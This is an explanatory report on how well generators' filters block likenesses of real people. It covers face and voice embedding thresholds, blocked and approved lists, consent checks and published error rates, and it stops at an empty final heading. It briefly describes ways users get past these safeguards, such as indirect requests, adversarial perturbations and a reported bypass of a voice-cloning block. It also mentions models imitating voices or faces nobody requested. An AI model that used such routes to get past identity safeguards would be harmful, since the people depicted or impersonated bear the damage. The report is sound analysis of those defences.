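# How robust are output filters that block generation of identifiable real people

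## How generators check for real people before and after producing an output

Image, video and voice generators can produce convincing likenesses of real people, and the companies that run them as online services try to keep some of those likenesses from reaching users. One of their tools is the output filter, which checks a finished image, video or sound before the user receives it. Output filters check for many things, including nudity and gore. An identity filter is an output filter that checks whether the result resembles a particular real person. It can make two kinds of error. A missed likeness is an output that gets through even though people would recognise a protected person in it. A false block is an output that the filter stops even though it shows no protected person, or shows one in a way the rules permit.

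Such filters work only when a company runs the model for the user, so the question of how robust they are applies only to hosted services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a study of how the law on sexual abuse imagery applies to AI, that developers can't see what happens to such a model once people have downloaded it.

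### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks an image service for a picture of a senator at a barbecue and uploads a photograph to work from. A prompt filter first checks the request. This filter can range from a list of forbidden names to a language model that reads the whole conversation. If the request passes, a language model may rewrite it, adding detail about the scene and sometimes removing a name. Another check examines the uploaded photograph, both alone and together with the text, since a harmless picture and a harmless-sounding instruction can combine into an edit that the service forbids. After the generator runs, an output filter checks the result, and the user gets either the picture or a refusal. A voice service can follow the same order with a sample recording in place of the photograph, and it may check that recording with speaker verification, software that decides whether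 a recording comes from a claimed speaker.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for an earlier image generator, lists five safeguards of this kind. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the image model, refused some of them outright. Classifiers screened the messages between ChatGPT and its users, and blocklists caught forbidden text in a range of categories. ChatGPT rewrote the remaining prompts, removing the names of public figures. Finally, image classifiers examined the pictures and could block them. Four of the five safeguards work on text, which makes economic sense because refusing a prompt avoids the expense of generating an image. A check on the finished picture runs only after the service has paid to generate it, as Alibaba AAIG's *InGuard* (2026) points out.

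In early trials, OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 occasionally produced public figures whom the user had not named, which a prompt filter cannot catch by looking for names. The company added refusals, a longer blocklist of public figures and an output classifier for their faces, and reported that few public figures got past these combined measures in its own tests.

Newer services run their checks in roughly this order but with different components. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against policy, followed by a "safety reasoning model" that examines the text and images going into the generator and the picture coming out. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation lists a "Celebrity" category, with one error code for prompts and another for finished images. It also lists a People/Face filter that blocks an output containing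 a person or face when the request's settings do not allow one. The People/Face filter only has to detect a face, while the Celebrity filter has to recognize whose face it is, which is harder. Google's table does not state the methods behind these categories. A company can also avoid the need for recognition by restricting uploads. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* reports that the company launched that video generator with restrictions on uploading any image of a photorealistic person, and any video at all.

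### How an identity filter compares faces

An identity filter built around face recognition starts by locating a face in the output. A neural network then turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that samples of one person lie close together. The filter compares this list with stored embeddings of the people the service protects. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

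where *a* is the embedding of the face in the output and *b* a stored reference. A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction; a value near 0 means that they have little in common. The operator picks a threshold, the score above which the filter treats the two samples as the same person and blocks the output. Voices work the same way, with a network that computes embeddings from speech.

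Researchers use the same procedure to measure how closely generated images resemble a person. *Fragile by Design* (2025), a study of methods for protecting portraits against imitation, first ran a face detector on each generated image, then computed embeddings with the face recognition network ArcFace and measured their cosine similarity to those of real photographs of the person. If the detector in a filter finds no face, the filter has nothing to compare and lets the image through, regardless of who is in it.

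*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a registry in which people file an embedding of their own face, and anyone can test whether an image lies within a distance *R* of it. For embeddings of length one, this is equivalent to setting a threshold on cosine similarity, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The registry keeps the stored embedding secret because a person whose face template leaks cannot change it as they would a password. Any service that protects people by face matching has the same problem, since it must hold biometric data on the people it protects. *ReVision* (2026) uses the Giphy Celebrity Detector to test whether public figures remain recognisable after its own safety edits, but the detector scores pictures against a set of known celebrities, so it cannot match private people.

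Setting the threshold means choosing between errors. In an invented example, a service protects one singer and checks ten generated pictures against her. Viewers would recognise her in five of them, which score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.38 (a profile view). The other five show other women and score 0.58 (a woman who looks much like her), 0.44, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Missed likenesses | False blocks | Precision | Recall |
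|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 2 | 71% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

Precision is the share of blocks that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the filter blocked. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system scores as the same person. It falls from two in five to zero as the threshold rises. No threshold eliminates both wrong blocks and missed violations, because the lookalike scores higher than two of the genuine pictures, and only a better embedding could separate them.

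Real algorithms show the same trade-off at far lower error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests them on large photo collections. Its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) plots the share of same-person pairs each algorithm misses against its false match rate. It has separate curves for men and women and for white, Asian and black people, because one fixed threshold can produce different error rates in different groups. A service that sets a single threshold for everyone may therefore protect some people better than others.

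Filtering is harder than a test on pairs of photographs suggests, partly because the filter compares each face with a whole list of people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) treats the false positive rate of a search as a function of both the number of people enrolled and the threshold. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million per comparison and the service protects 10,000 people. If the comparisons are independent, a face that belongs to none of them has a chance of about 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or 1%, of matching someone on the list.

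The other is rarity. Suppose one output in ten thousand shows a protected person, and the filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking one in a thousand of the others. In a million outputs, it makes 99 correct blocks and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is around 9% despite its low error rates. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. At that volume, a filter that wrongly decided one in ten thousand would make 400,000 errors a week.

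### Four questions that people run together

There are at least four separate questions about whether software can catch a generator's output, though discussions of deepfakes often treat them as a single question. A tool that does well on one may be useless for the others.

Spoofing detectors judge whether a recording is genuine human speech or has been synthesized or manipulated. Similar detectors exist for images, and watermarks and provenance labels serve the same purpose. OpenAI, for example, attaches provenance metadata and an invisible watermark to pictures from Images 2.5 so that other people can later tell they are synthetic. A generator's operator does not need these tools for its own output, which it already knows is synthetic, but it cannot be sure that a voice sample or photograph uploaded by a user is authentic.

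An identity filter checks whom an output resembles, but its similarity score only approximates human recognition, which is the standard for deciding whether it has missed a likeness. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews a century and a half of court cases and concludes that a consensus of viewers defines a likeness, "rather than any single objective trait". In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of sight. A face embedding couldn't detect that likeness because the picture shows no face to measure. Mai and colleagues find no legal guidance on how similar an output must be before it identifies someone, and they cite research in which human judgements of identity diverge from computed similarity. They also describe a study that used a similarity threshold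 to match synthetic faces to real ones. Human reviewers found that some of the matches had no visible face, and they disagreed about others.

The operator uses a list to decide whether a person is protected, since the image alone can't settle this. The list may name people whose likeness the service refuses to produce, or it may contain the only faces or voices the service is allowed to produce. Errors can arise at this step even when no face is involved. In a forum post titled *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer complained that Google's image service had rejected a request for a close-up of a determined-looking "John Smith" in a sharp suit. The error code in the post is the one that Google's documentation for Gemini images assigns to a celebrity in the prompt. This may be a false block, probably triggered by an ordinary name, but one complaint isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

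The same face may be acceptable in a news illustration and forbidden in an advertisement. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptability as depending on both the image and the policy in force, and its test set reflects this. Three AI models recorded plain facts about each image, such as whether it had a medical context, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a decision to pass or block. Of the 265 images in the test set, 262 pass under some policies and are blocked under others. A filter can therefore recognise a person correctly and still make the wrong decision. Another developer complains of this in the post *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, saying the company had a signed licence from the artist whose photographs it was using.

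A face matcher and a list can together check whether an image resembles a protected person, but they cannot judge how the likeness is being used. A general vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together, can help with this because it can take account of a caption, a uniform or the user's stated purpose. Operators can also change its instructions without retraining a classifier. OpenAI's safety reasoning model is of this type. It is less clear how well such models recognise faces. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested openly available models on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best model averaged 81.1% over six standard test sets, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated face recogniser and 50% for guessing. The datasets' licences kept commercial models out of the comparison, and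 the field has advanced since, so these figures do not measure OpenAI's monitor. They are still a reason to test recognition separately before relying on a general model for it. A general model also still needs a threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) had such models return a similarity score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide which score counts as a match.

### What robustness means

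A robust identity filter has low rates of both missed and false matches under ordinary variation, deliberate evasion and new generators. Good results under one of these conditions are weak evidence of good results under the others.

Ordinary changes in age, pose and lighting can make a face harder to recognise, even when nobody is trying to fool the filter. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's dedicated recogniser correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person for 99.83% of pairs in a standard collection of web photographs, 98.28% when the pictures could be thirty years apart, and 92.08% when the pose differed sharply. Its error rate was therefore 0.17% on the standard collection and nearly 8% on the pairs with different poses. The pose result is probably more relevant to a filter, because generators can produce any pose a user wants, along with paintings, wigs and stage make-up.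 Even that result comes from real photographs, though, not generated images.

Some users deliberately try to evade the filter, and they may be able to try again after each refusal. They might describe someone without giving the name (an indirect request) or make a small change to an image or sound, chosen to make a recognition system err (an adversarial perturbation). Average accuracy on a fixed set of photographs is a poor measure of resistance to these users, because they search for the cases where the filter fails.

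A new generator can make a filter less effective even if nobody has attacked or altered the filter. Face recognisers learn largely from photographs, and *InGuard* warns that image detectors may need adapting when they move from natural images to generated ones. A new model may draw the same singer slightly differently, so that people still recognise her but her similarity score falls. If the operator doesn't adjust the threshold, the filter will miss more likenesses. A published error rate therefore applies only to the generator it was measured on, and the operator has to measure it again when the model changes.

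## Lists of blocked people and lists of approved voices

An operator that wants to keep real people out of its outputs has to decide whether to allow or refuse faces and voices that aren't on its list. With a blocked list, the operator names the people the service must not generate and allows everything else. With an approved list, it names the few voices or faces the service may generate and refuses everything else. Both can use the same embeddings and similarity score, but the filter's task is much easier with an approved list.

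### Why approving is easier than blocking

Write *s(x, p)* for the similarity between an output *x* and the stored reference for person *p*, and *t* for the threshold. A blocked list *B* stops the output when

$$\max_{p\in B} s(x,p)\ \ge\ t$$

so one high score against anybody on the list is enough. With an approved list, the service already knows which voice *a* the output should have, and the filter stops the output when

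$$s(x,a)\ <\ t$$

Checking a voice against a list of blocked people takes one comparison per person, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false match. Checking that it matches the intended approved voice takes only one comparison. The reference recordings are usually better for approved voices too, because a company that hires an actor for a preset voice can record as much clean speech as it likes, while its samples of a senator may have to come from public speeches and interviews.

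The same recogniser mistake also has different effects in the two designs. Suppose the recogniser handles whispering badly, so that a whispered output scores low against every stored voice. A blocked list lets the whisper through even if any listener would recognise the senator, while an approved list stops it even if the voice is the hired actor's. Blocking the actor's voice interrupts the user's conversation, so an operator with an approved list can set a strict threshold and accept some false blocks. Letting the senator's voice through harms somebody who may never have used the service.

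A list of blocked people protects only those on it, while a list of approved voices protects everyone whose voice differs audibly from the approved ones, even if the operator doesn't know who they are or have a recording of them. The approved list's remaining weakness is that an approved voice may happen to resemble somebody else's, and the filter will pass that voice every time.

An approved list suits an assistant that speaks in a few house voices. It doesn't work for a voice-cloning product, because customers want to use voices the company has never heard. The company could let customers add voices to the list, but matching the output to the list would then show only that it resembles the uploaded recording. The company would still need to check whether the person speaking in that recording agreed. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which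 previewed a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample, argued that any broad release of such technology should include both a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and a no-go list of prominent figures.

### GPT-4o's approved voices

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, takes in and produces audio within one neural network, so it can pick up a voice from a conversation and continue in it. In testing, OpenAI found that on rare occasions the model imitated the user's voice without being asked to. A prompt filter can't catch this, because the prompt doesn't request the imitation. The same is true of the public figures that DALL·E 3 drew unasked.

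OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) announced that GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices recorded by professional actors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company enforced this by training the model on example answers in the selected voice, then adding a separate classifier that compares the speaker in the output with the chosen preset and blocks the output if they differ. The classifier runs while the model is still generating, so it has to work from unfinished speech, and a listener may hear a moment of the wrong voice before the classifier blocks it. OpenAI does not report how much speech the classifier needs to detect a mismatch.

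In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English, and 0.95 and 1.0 in other languages. The recall depends on which voices were tested. The samples included other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human speakers. Many of these samples probably sound quite unlike the chosen preset. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations", but it does not say how large a deviation must be to count as meaningful, describe any test with voices chosen to evade the classifier, or give a sample count. If the test included 100 violations and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%; with 1,000 violations, it could be as high as 0.3%.

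The precision figure is harder to read, because it depends on how many violations the testers put into the test set. Let π be the share of violations in the set, *r* the recall, *P* the precision and *f* the share of innocent cases that the filter blocks. Then

$$P=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=r\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

OpenAI does not state π. If half the set consisted of violations, a precision of 0.96 with perfect recall means that the filter blocked 0.04/0.96, or about 4.2%, of the innocent cases. In real use, violations are much rarer than that. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains one. Out of a million conversations, the filter would then correctly stop 100 and wrongly stop about 41,700, and only 0.24% of its blocks would be right. The same published precision leads to very different results under other assumptions about the test set:

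| Violations in the test set | Innocent cases blocked | Share of blocks that are right at one violation in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.042% | 19% |

Users notice the rate in the middle column. At 4.2%, one innocent conversation in 24 would break off. Customers would hardly have tolerated that, so violations probably made up less than half of OpenAI's set. This is a guess, because OpenAI published no false block rate. A low share of correct blocks is also less of a problem in this design than in most, since a wrong block only ends a conversation that the user can restart.

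A drop in precision from 0.96 to 0.95 means 5.3 false blocks for every 100 correct ones instead of 4.2, about a quarter more. If the English and non-English test sets had the same mix of conversations, the filter would wrongly cut off about a quarter more non-English conversations than English ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may cut off more non-English conversations than necessary.

These figures are now more than two years old. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that became the default in ChatGPT in July 2026. OpenAI's testers tried to make the models impersonate people with the surrounding safeguards switched off, and OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among the areas where the models followed policy by default. This is encouraging because it suggests that training alone now prevents much of what the classifier was meant to catch. But the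 card gives scores only for categories such as sexual content, self-harm and personal data, and does not report precision or recall for voice matching. The 2024 figures are for a different generator, so they cannot be used instead.

### DALL·E 3 and the blocked list for images

OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 show how well a list of blocked people worked for images. These results are historical, since OpenAI's later image models use a different set of checks and The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* gives 12 May 2026 as DALL·E 3's retirement date.

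Public figures were common in the early version's outputs. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from its first trial and found about 3,500 images of public figures, a little under 2.6%. At that rate, the invented filter from the previous section would be right in 96% of its blocks, compared with only 9% at one violation in 10,000. However, an output filter that runs after a prompt filter seldom operates at the original rate. The better the prompt filter works, the fewer real violations reach the output filter, and the larger the share of its blocks that are mistakes.

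For the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for pictures of public figures, and the testers ran them through DALL·E 3 with its safeguards on. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none of the images made with the safeguards OpenAI added for launch.

Zero out of 500 does not establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no public figure in 500 attempts is (1 − *p*)^500. Setting this to 5% gives

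$$p = 1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.006$$

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or one success in every 167 requests. The improvement itself is beyond doubt. Had the rate stayed at 2.5%, the chance of 500 clean images in a row would have been about three in a million.

These prompts were also easy to handle, because they asked for public figures explicitly and ChatGPT could often rewrite them to remove the name. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT changed a head of state to a generic political leader. The second test used 500 prompts from the trial that OpenAI had found likely to produce public figures, most of them less explicit. About 0.7% produced a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image component refused 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without a public figure.

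That 0.7% is three or four prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%. It also understates how often the pictures users received showed a public figure, because the denominator includes refusals. Users received a picture that had passed every check in about 37% of cases, and about 1.9% of those pictures (0.7/37.2) showed a public figure.

Neither test isolates the identity filter. The refusals behind the 29.0% figure could come from any part of the image component, such as the output classifier. A name-based blocklist backed by a mediocre face classifier could produce the same totals as a poor blocklist backed by an excellent one. For scoring, a classifier first looked for faces, GPT-4 named them, and people reviewed the labelled faces. If GPT-4 failed to recognise someone, the image may have counted as clean, so the filters could have missed more likenesses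 than OpenAI reported.

OpenAI gave no false block rate for public figures either. It did publish one for its classifier of sexualised images, which on one test set caught 88.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the other images. Without the same figure for public figures, nobody outside the company can tell how many pictures of ordinary people those safeguards blocked.

### ElevenLabs' no-go voices

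ElevenLabs sells voice cloning, so it cannot refuse every voice it doesn't know. Instead, it keeps a list of blocked voices, which it calls "no-go voices". ElevenLabs first described the list as a way to stop clones of candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, starting with those in the United States and Britain. In *An update on our preparation for elections*, the company said it had blocked hundreds of voices, including those of elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. Its help page, *What are No-Go Voices?*, now refers to "prominent public figures" and says the company is evaluating further voices.

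ElevenLabs runs this check on the audio samples that customers upload, before a clone exists. It needs only one check per clone, whereas an output filter would have to check every sentence the clone speaks. The sample is also usually a recording of real speech, which is what speaker recognition software is mostly trained on. However, once the service has accepted the sample, this safeguard does not restrict what the clone sounds like, though ElevenLabs also moderates content for other reasons.

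ElevenLabs revises the list using current events, user reports, its own monitoring and outside intelligence. A new candidate or a suddenly famous singer is unprotected until the company adds them. The help page does not name the people on the list or give an error rate, so a moderately well-known actor cannot tell from it whether the block applies to her.

404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that journalists got around the block in 2024. This shows that the safeguard could fail at the time, but not how often it did, and ElevenLabs has since expanded it. Huo (2024), in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*, covered a report that found several popular cloning tools would imitate political leaders despite their guardrails.

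### Checking for consent

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, looked at a different group of potential victims in March 2025. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of one of the organisation's employees, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the legal right to the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) notes that publicly accessible audio was enough for these four products. Descript required a recorded statement of consent, which Consumer Reports considered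 easy to get around. Resemble AI's safeguards were better than a tick box but also fallible.

The review covered six products and used one employee's voice, so it could establish which safeguards existed but could not measure a failure rate. It does show the limit of the no-go list, because ElevenLabs was already blocking hundreds of famous voices by then, but the list did not protect an employee of a consumer organisation.

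A ticked box records a promise that the service cannot test. A stronger check is to have the speaker record their consent. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) presents a demonstration called a consent gate. A language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model. The speaker reads it aloud, and speech recognition software compares the spoken words with the text. If they match, the system allows cloning, and the cloning model learns the voice from that same recording.

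Using one recording for both consent and cloning ensures that the system clones the voice that gave consent. Because the wording is new each time, an old recording won't work, and Hugging Face recommends recording directly from a microphone, with no option to upload a file. But the software checks only the words, and Hugging Face acknowledges that synthetic speech from another system could supply them. It suggests adding provenance checks, a comparison of speaker embeddings or metadata from live capture. This kind of gate therefore needs a spoofing detector as well as a speech recogniser, and it can be no more reliable than the weaker of the two.

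Commercial services verify a speaker's consent in different ways. OpenAI now offers custom voices made from recordings, but only to eligible customers who go through its sales team, and at most 20 per organisation. The speaker must read a fixed statement in one of 16 languages, and the service rejects the request if the words depart from the script or the voice does not match a separate sample. Because the script is fixed, a recording of it is weaker evidence that the speaker made it for this request than a recording of a new script would be. ElevenLabs's Voice CAPTCHA compares the uploaded sample with the user reading a newly generated script in real time, and the company requires technological verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. Microsoft has speakers record a statement naming themselves and the company that will use the voice, which at least ties the consent to a particular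 customer.

Comparing a consent recording with a voice sample requires speaker verification. A loose threshold accepts a relative who sounds like the person in the sample, while a strict one rejects genuine speakers who have a cold or a cheap microphone. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI gives an error rate for its check.

Some genuine speakers cannot pass a check that asks them to read a sentence and compares it with an earlier recording. In its 2024 preview of Voice Engine, OpenAI described doctors who used audio from a video a young patient had recorded for a school project to restore her voice after a brain tumour had taken her fluent speech. Such a check might well have refused her. People who have lost their voices are among those with the most to gain from cloning, so an operator needs another way to establish their consent, such as a hospital vouching for it.

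Consent to the making of a voice is also little guide to how the voice will later be used. OpenAI accepts one consent recording for several voices if the same actor is making several attempts. If an actor agreed to narrate training videos, speaker verification cannot stop the customer from having the voice read something else, though a contract may cover this.

Consent checks cannot work without a recording. OpenAI also lets any API customer create voices from written descriptions, up to 100 per organisation, without a consent recording. In its documentation, OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person and warns that voices may not be unique, but it does not describe comparing the finished voice with those of real people. Only a blocked list could catch an accidental resemblance in these voices, and only to people on the list.

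### Sora's approved list of faces

OpenAI tried an approved list for people's appearance in Sora, its video service. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, OpenAI blocked requests for public figures and any video containing a real person, except users who had enrolled their own likeness through a feature called cameo. Enrolled users controlled who could use their likeness. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), which OpenAI published after renaming the feature "characters", states that people could withdraw permission at any time and see every video with their character in it, including other users' drafts. This partly answers the objection about later use, because people can inspect the results as well as the initial request.

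The rule is much harder to enforce for video than for GPT-4o's voices. GPT-4o should produce only its preset voices. Sora had to be able to invent people, so a face that matched no enrolled user might belong to a fictional character or a real stranger, and the filter had no reference for telling them apart. The ban on uploading pictures of photorealistic people probably provided most of the protection. OpenAI published no error rate for identity matching in Sora. The closest figure in its safety tests is for sexual content that used somebody's likeness. The safeguards blocked 98.4% of that content and let through 97.6% of benign material. Those tests measure whether the filter recognised forbidden content, so a harmless-looking video of someone who had never agreed to appear would not count as a failure.

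OpenAI loosened the upload rule in March 2026. Users could animate photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented, but the content rules were stricter than for enrolled characters. For anyone who was neither famous nor enrolled, the identity safeguard became the user's declaration, much like the tick boxes that Consumer Reports had criticised a year earlier.

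The arrangement ended before outsiders could learn much from it. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring Sora back.

### People who are on no list

Blocked lists cover famous people, but many victims of cloning are not famous. Consumer Reports cites scammers who used synthetic voices to pose as family members in distress. A list of politicians and singers cannot stop such scams, however accurate the matching. Tests such as DALL·E 3's, which counted only public figures, also do not measure how often a filter fails to block likenesses of private people.

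A private person's likeness also usually comes from a different source than a public figure's. A generator may have learned a president's face from thousands of captioned photographs, but it has probably seen few of an ordinary accountant, so a user who wants her in a picture has to supply one. The upload is therefore the natural place to protect her. A service can refuse uploads of people, as Sora did at first, or require live proof that the person in the sample is the one giving permission. Both measures also hinder harmless uses, such as a birthday video for a grandmother, which may be why companies keep relying on attestation.

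The upload check fails when the service itself supplies the photographs. *New Meta AI App Disabled After Pushback* (NewsRadio 1000 KTOK, 2026) reports that Meta's image generator Muse Image used public Instagram content without explicit consent, and that Meta disabled the generator in July 2026. The critics named in the article, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA, represent performers. Most people with a public Instagram account have no comparable organisation to complain for them.

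An operator could invite everybody to enrol in a blocked list, like the face registry described in the previous section. Errors would increase with the size of the list and soon make the filter unusable, at least at today's false match rates. The operator would also have to protect more biometric data, and software that can recognise any member of the public could be used for surveillance. OpenAI treats voice identification as a privacy risk in its own right, particularly for private individuals, and trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker from the voice alone. In OpenAI's tests, the model handled 98% of such requests correctly at release, up from 83% in an early version.

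## Filters that judge how a likeness is used

A filter that judges how a picture portrays someone can protect people whose faces it has no record of. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an accountant and asks for an edit that shows her lying beaten in an alley. The service can refuse without her name or a stored embedding of her face, as long as it establishes that the photograph shows a real person and that the edit would degrade her. The same rule allows a picture of a president shaking hands, which a blocklist that includes the president would stop.

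Judging how a likeness is used is harder than identifying whose it is. An identity filter compares embeddings and produces a similarity score, while a filter that judges use has to classify a depiction as satire, news, harassment or fraud, and careful people may disagree about which it is.

### From public figures to harmful depictions

OpenAI at first tried to block all images of real people. In January 2024, it announced that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including election candidates, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*.

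The company dropped that rule in March 2025, when it built an image generator into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a system that makes photorealistic pictures and can transform images the user supplies. It could often draw a public figure from a text prompt alone, and OpenAI decided not to block it from drawing adult public figures. They would get the same protection as people in uploaded photographs. OpenAI would try to block pictures that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content or instructions for crime, along with photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted. OpenAI expected the change to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

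Jang (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of model behaviour, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang wrote that broad restrictions always feel safest, but that companies rarely count what those restrictions prevent, such as jokes and uses that nobody on the staff thought of. Jang also did not want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so in Jang's account the opt-out list was open to anyone the models can depict. The card mentions only public figures.

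The 2025 rule changed what counts as an error. A picture of a senator at a barbecue was a missed likeness under the 2024 rule but is now an acceptable output, so refusing it is a false block.

For the 2025 launch, OpenAI published both kinds of error, though across all its policies and not for likenesses alone. It tested the prompt and output filters by themselves, then added the refusals of the chat model that receives the request first:

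| Test set | Broke policy, filters only | Broke policy, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, filters only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The rows contain different mixes of requests, so they are hard to compare. Within the first two rows, the chat model's refusals improved safety modestly but blocked many more permitted requests. This loss was greatest for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the category closest to bullying someone with a picture. On the outside testers' conversations in that category, the refusals cut violations from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%, or about one permitted request in five. On prompts modelled on real use, wrongful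 refusals stayed below 1%, presumably because most such requests are far from breaking the rules.

Some rules also depend on a fact that software has to judge. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to photographs of children, so a classifier had to decide whether an uploaded picture showed a child or an adult. On a test set of close to 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children. It recognised 99% of photorealistic people as people, so most of the misclassified adults must have been labelled as children. The tuning is defensible, but it means that a young-looking adult could have trouble editing a picture of herself.

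### Two checks that miss some of the same pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the danger in terms of what images depict. It warns that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, including political and sexual ones.

OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts it wrote to elicit forbidden images in every category it tracks. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image broke policy. For each violating image, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt check would have blocked the request and whether the image check would have blocked the image. It ran the test in the standard mode and in a thinking mode, which reasons and uses tools such as web search before generating an image. The thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran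 the same prompts again to collect enough.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Misses expected if the checks were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

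The last row is a calculation from OpenAI's counts. In standard mode the image check missed 87 of the 685 violations and the prompt check missed 156. If a miss by one had no bearing on a miss by the other, both would miss

$$\frac{87}{685}\times\frac{156}{685}\approx 2.9\%$$

of them, or about 20 images. They missed 27. In thinking mode the same sum predicts about 56 misses, and there were 58.

The extra misses in standard mode mean that the two checks tend to miss some of the same violations. The prompt check caught 78% of the violations that the image check also caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed. This would happen if innocent-sounding requests tended to produce pictures whose harm is hard to see. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore expect too few misses, here 20 instead of 27. The overlap is small, though. If the prompt check had caught nothing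 that the image check missed, the combined miss rate would have been 12.7%. An overlap of seven images is also at the edge of what chance could produce, with a probability of about 5% on a standard test. The two extra images in thinking mode could easily be due to chance.

A fixed set of prompts may understate how often a determined user can get past both checks, because it includes only the cases its writers thought of that both checks miss.

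Thinking mode has a lower detection rate than standard mode, but users saw about the same share of violating images in both (0.84% of all images in thinking mode and 0.87% in standard mode). OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures, so fewer violations reach the checks. Those that do are probably harder to catch, which would explain the lower detection rate. A company can therefore accurately describe the same system as 87.5% effective, which is the share of violations caught, or as 99.2% safe, which counts every harmless image as a success.

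### What the Images 2.5 figures cover

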